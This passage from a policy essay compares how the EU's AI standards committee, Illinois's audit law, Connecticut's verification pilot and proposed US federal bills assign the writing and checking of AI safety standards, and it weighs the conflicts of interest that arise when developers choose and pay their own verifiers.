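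JTC 21's record only partly supports this defence. The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, 15 months before most duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start. The committee missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, partly because companies would not have the standards in time. Company experts had not made the process quick, but they don't deserve all the blame. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and few engineers had ever written a standard to protect fundamental rights. Still, companies that dislike a rule can gain from a delay even if they didn't cause it.

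In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public consultation could skip the usual final vote. The first draft, on how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems, went out for consultation that month. The shortcut saves time by giving more control to the small drafting groups. It also removes a late chance to object, which matters most to organisations that couldn't afford to attend the earlier meetings.

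The evidence on weak requirements is more favourable to JTC 21. The committee could have saved time by copying existing international standards, which many companies already use. The Commission's research centre warned in 2024 that those standards focus on risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could manage its own legal and financial risks well and still refuse loans unfairly. JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard instead of adopting the international one. Company experts can evidently produce a more demanding standard than the existing one, at least when the Commission can refuse to list a weak one. The Forum has no equivalent of the Commission, and the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning wouldn't have one either.

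### Rules that would reduce company control

Limits on voting would help most where companies now have a majority. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards writers in the United States, normally expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards. The Forum would need 12 directors from outside the industry to meet that limit while keeping its six developers on the board. JTC 21 could apply the limit to its drafting groups, which make most of the detailed decisions. It should count a consultant who works mainly for AI companies as an industry member, or companies could get round the limit by hiring consultants.

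Seats are of little use to independent experts who can't afford to take part. Employing thirty of them half-time, at a full-time cost of €120,000 a year each, would cost €1.8 million a year. That is less than the Forum's annual income, and a small charge on the companies that use the standards could cover it. A public body or a panel of civil society groups would have to choose the experts, because if the companies both paid and chose them, they would in effect be buying more seats for themselves. The EU already offers grants to individual standards experts, but short grants suit occasional contributions better than years of drafting.

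Standards bodies should also publish drafts free of charge, along with the comments they receive, their reasons for rejecting any of them, and each drafter's employer and funder. Readers could then see who had asked to weaken a requirement. CEN and CENELEC earn money from selling finished standards through their national members, so free publication would reduce their income. The argument for openness is stronger since 2024, when the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required access to certain toy safety standards because they formed part of EU law. A few details, such as test questions about pathogens, would have to stay private, but the rules on who chooses an evaluator and who can publish its findings are safe to publish.

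## Laws that call for private verification: Illinois, Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act

Europe's AI Act gives legal weight to privately written standards but lets most companies assess their own compliance. American lawmakers have focused on who does the checking. Illinois has made outside audits compulsory for the largest developers, Connecticut will offer a modest legal benefit to companies that volunteer to be verified, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require outside checks nationwide. Connecticut's law and the federal bill rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers.

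### Regulation as a market

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". In her version, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. It then licenses private regulators and holds them accountable for safety, and developers must pay one of them for oversight. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into a model bill that legislatures can adopt, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI.

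Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that detailed rules would soon be outdated. Private verifiers could hire specialists and update their tests without waiting for a new law. The congressional sponsors of the FRONTIER Act's predecessor called IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

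Competition among verifiers is meant to keep their standards high, but it could also lower them. Verifiers will compete on skill if buyers want the one that finds the most problems, but a developer that only needs a certificate may prefer the cheapest and least intrusive verifier.

Hadfield's version requires developers to buy oversight, while Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version they can choose to join in return for a trusted certificate and more legal certainty. A voluntary scheme has to offer companies a reward, and lawmakers have disagreed about how large it should be.

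### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification.

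The audit requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the required subjects, which include catastrophic risk assessment and mitigation, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally. The law specifies the subjects, but the developer writes most of the promises that the auditor will check.

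An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had kept every promise in a weak framework. SaferAI gave the median company's framework a score of 18%, and full compliance with such a framework wouldn't reassure many people. Audits give developers another reason to write vague frameworks, since an auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

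Illinois requires frameworks to cover internal use, so the attack on Hugging Face shows the value and the limit of this approach. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor its agents' reasoning during every internal evaluation, an auditor could have reported that the monitoring was not running. Without that promise, the auditor might have had nothing to report.

Some developers will probably have auditors long before Illinois requires them. Stan reports that six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, promised the White House to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors they choose now will have a year to learn their systems before the Illinois requirement begins, which would make them hard to replace with stricter ones.

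### Connecticut's pilot and the failed California bill

Connecticut's law comes closer to Hadfield's model because the state approves the verifiers. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot with at most five IVOs from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030. The pilot covers AI models in general, so both a frontier developer and a small firm with a medical chatbot could take part.

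The process would work as follows:

1. A would-be IVO names the risks it will check and proposes an acceptable level for each. It also proposes measurements, target values and a method for monitoring verified models.
2. The application describes the IVO's staff, its governance and its policies for avoiding conflicts of interest.
3. If the department approves, the two sign an agreement that fixes the scope of the checks and the minimum auditing standards.
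4. A company asks the IVO to verify its model. If the company later makes a material change to the model, the IVO must have a procedure for reassessing it and, if necessary, suspending the verification.
5. The IVO shares data with the department and reports to it every year.

When the legislature approved a pilot, Fathom said that IVOs would check products against safety standards set by the state. The enacted text gives IVOs a larger role by letting each one propose its own definition of acceptable risk. The department can refuse a weak proposal, but it has to run the pilot "within available appropriations" and may have few staff who can recognize one. Two IVOs could also propose different limits for the same risk, and a company could apply to the more lenient one.

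The Act does not set a fee or specify who pays it. Any "independent third-party entity" can apply, whether it is a nonprofit or a company. The department can remove an IVO that turns out not to be independent, but the Act does not define independence. For example, it does not limit the share of an IVO's income that can come from one client or prohibit an IVO from selling consulting to a company it verifies. The department could add such rules to its agreements.

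A verified company gets some help in court. Suppose an IVO has verified that a home-repair chatbot rarely gives advice that could electrocute someone, and a customer who followed its advice is electrocuted. If the family sues, the company can show the court its verification, but the family can still win. The company can't use the verification to defend itself against the attorney general or a state agency.

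The pilot is also meant to prevent harm to privacy, but verification counts as evidence only in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. A privacy check would not help a company in court if its chatbot leaked a customer's address.

The Act makes an exception for a company that acted recklessly, misled its IVO or ignored a required correction. Legislators presumably wanted to deny such a company the benefit, but the exception cancels the whole provision, including the ban on using verification against the attorney general. A company's lawyer could therefore argue that misconduct had freed it from that ban. A court might well reject the argument, and the legislature could easily remove the doubt by rewording the exception.

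California considered a much larger reward for developers in SB 813, which Fathom backed. The attorney general would have accredited private organisations to set standards, and developers that met the standards would have earned a shield against lawsuits for harm. The bill failed in the 2026 session. The shield would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but people harmed by a model that a lenient certifier had wrongly approved could have lost their claim to compensation.

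Connecticut's smaller benefit protects victims better, but it may attract few companies. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 and may consider industry participation. That leaves only 18 months to approve IVOs, verify models and observe any harm. This should be enough time to learn whether companies want verification, but probably not whether it makes their models safer.

### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

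The federal proposal has changed several times. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have restricted state AI laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower restriction on the states. Trahan has since revised the bill again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the latest version doesn't override stronger state laws and still relies on IVOs. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, and it has not become law.

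The July bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with more revenue and larger development budgets had heavier duties.

The FRONTIER Act separated two jobs that Illinois either leaves to a single auditor or assigns to no one. An ordinary auditor would certify that a large developer followed its own published framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed IVO would also judge whether the framework, if followed, was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this design for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would be hard to change.

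The second check would fix the main weakness of the Illinois law. A developer could not satisfy an IVO just by keeping undemanding promises, because the IVO would also have to approve the promises. But this would give the IVO a great deal of discretion, and developers would prefer an IVO that was easy to convince.

The July bill left much of the regulation of IVOs for later. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have written the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. That official could have adopted a strict limit on IVOs' income from clients, or no limit. Under the revised version, the government could block a dangerous model, but there would still be no binding federal safety standards for an IVO to apply.

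| | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 | Bill, revised since July 2026 |
| Who writes the standard | Mostly the developer, on subjects the law lists | The IVO proposes it and the state approves | The developer writes a framework and the IVO judges it (July text) |
| Who chooses the verifier | The developer | The developer, if it takes part | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
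| Who pays | The developer, as the auditor's client | Not fixed by the Act | The developer |
| Who can be a verifier | An independent third party | Any approved independent entity, for-profit or not | Licensed private organisations |
| Rules on conflicts | The auditor must be independent | The IVO proposes a policy; the state can remove one that isn't independent | Left to a Commerce official (July text) |
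| What the public sees | The developer's framework, and audit results under the law's publication rules | Participation must be "transparent to the public"; the IVO's annual report goes to the state | The largest developers' frameworks |
| Legal benefit to the developer | Compliance with a legal duty | Evidence in some injury and damage cases | The July text limited new state rules; the revision keeps stronger state laws |

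Fathom describes the IVO model as having "three separate entities" for building the system, testing it and setting the standard. None of these measures fully separates these roles. In Illinois the builder writes most of the standard, and in Connecticut the tester proposes it. The July FRONTIER Act set a public goal of adequate protection from catastrophic risk, but let the tester decide what was adequate.

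### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals

OpenAI published its own plan for federal law on 2 June 2026. Under its main idea, "reverse federalism", Congress would copy the state laws into federal law and then stop the states from adding to them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The laws to be copied included Illinois's SB 315, so the plan would have made outside audits compulsory nationwide. OpenAI also wanted to strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

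This would spare developers from following a different law in each state, and a national audit rule would cover more of the country than Illinois can. But it would make the rules harder to strengthen. The audit requirement that OpenAI wanted to copy exists because Illinois was free to go further than California and New York.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the bill would also require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would certify themselves. The Commerce Department could not license them, set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model.

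Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors under this bill would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A licence lets the government remove the worst auditors, though it does not prevent this competition. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that passed everyone could keep certifying itself.

An unfavorable evaluation would also have had limited legal effect. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to either the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

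The draft would override the Illinois audit law along with California's and New York's frontier AI laws. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a bill that does this should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He attributes its weak enforcement to Anthropic's fear of a "capricious executive branch" that has already targeted the company. That fear is a legitimate reason for Anthropic to want courts involved, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should be able to certify themselves. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

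### Developers hiring their own referees

The LawAI essay argues that licensing doesn't solve the central problem of the IVO model, which is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Gujarat's old system had the same problem, even though an auditor could lose its certificate for false reports.

Supporters of IVOs can reply that losing a licence would hurt much more than losing a client. Fathom makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, under which the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". The auditor in the earlier invented example expected an honest report to cost it $300,000 and had a 5% chance of getting caught after a false pass. The penalty would have to exceed

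$300,000 ÷ 0.05 = $6 million

before honesty paid better. A licence could easily be worth that much to a large verifier. If an IVO earned a profit of $1 million a year, losing ten years of business would be a sufficient deterrent, provided that the government would actually revoke the licence.

When there are few licences, as in Connecticut, each is worth more, so an IVO has more to lose. But a government with few IVOs may hesitate to close one, especially if its clients could not find another. Each developer would also be an unusually valuable client. If six developers divided their work equally among three IVOs, each developer would supply half of its IVO's verification income, far more than other professions consider safe.

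Detection is the weaker part of the argument. Connecticut can remove an IVO if a verified model causes the harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This could work reasonably well for common accidents, but it would come too late for a catastrophe. An IVO that expects a catastrophe to be very unlikely may also not worry much about losing its licence over one.

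LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, though this would do less to prevent disasters too large for any policy to cover. Another remedy would be to keep the IVOs but have the licensing authority assign one to each developer, under the "pay but not select" rule. This would suit a compulsory law like the FRONTIER Act better than Connecticut's voluntary pilot.

### Fathom's case for accreditation

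Fathom acknowledges the conflict of interest. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that a "pay-for-play business" will always seem less impartial. He proposes an accreditation body to check that all verifiers follow the same rules. Fathom also wants a professional code on independence, agreed standards for evaluations and clearer rules on who is liable when a system passes a test and later causes harm.

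Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would start with accreditation because clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. This is a good argument for screening out bad evaluators, which Anthropic's draft would not have done. It is less convincing as an answer to LawAI, since a developer could still choose the friendliest evaluator on the approved list.

Fathom's interviews also show how hard it would be to keep clients from shaping the standards used to judge them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation that evaluates AI, says she always works with the client to define a good result. One client worried that an AI system in a car could distract the driver, and her team had to build a test for this because none existed. A client's knowledge is useful for designing such a test, but a verifier that decided whether to license that client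 would need someone else to approve the pass mark.

Fathom's interest is different from a verifier's. It describes itself as a charity funded by philanthropists, and it refuses donations from corporations, including frontier developers. But it spent two years developing the IVO model, wrote a model bill and campaigned for legislation in several states, so its reputation depends on whether lawmakers adopt the idea and whether it works. It also gave money to AVERI, whose audit standards could become more important under such laws. The three evaluators it interviewed all work for businesses that could gain customers from compulsory or officially recognised verification. Their practical experience is valuable, but they are not neutral judges of whether private verification is the best system.

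### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have the government test AI models. Hashim and colleagues report that its evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, but IVOs would do the testing.

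Government evaluators would not need the developer to hire them again, and the law could guarantee them access that METR and Apollo have to negotiate. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. A private verifier could check whether the company kept to such a limit, but the public might not accept a private verifier setting one.

The drawback of the draft is that most of its measures, other than the emergency orders the Commerce Secretary could issue almost immediately, would take 18 months to start. The government would also have to compete for the field's few specialists.

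Political pressure could replace commercial pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration could use such a link to speed up approval for a company it favoured or hold back one it disliked. Fixed terms for the evaluators' leaders and published reasons for each decision would make this harder.

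Many campaign groups want the government to set the standards but do not insist that it run every test. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including FAR.AI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. FAR.AI might gain paid work from such a law, although its 10% limit on developers' fees would restrict how much it could accept. The groups also asked Congress to let states pass stronger rules, which would preserve laws like the one in Illinois.
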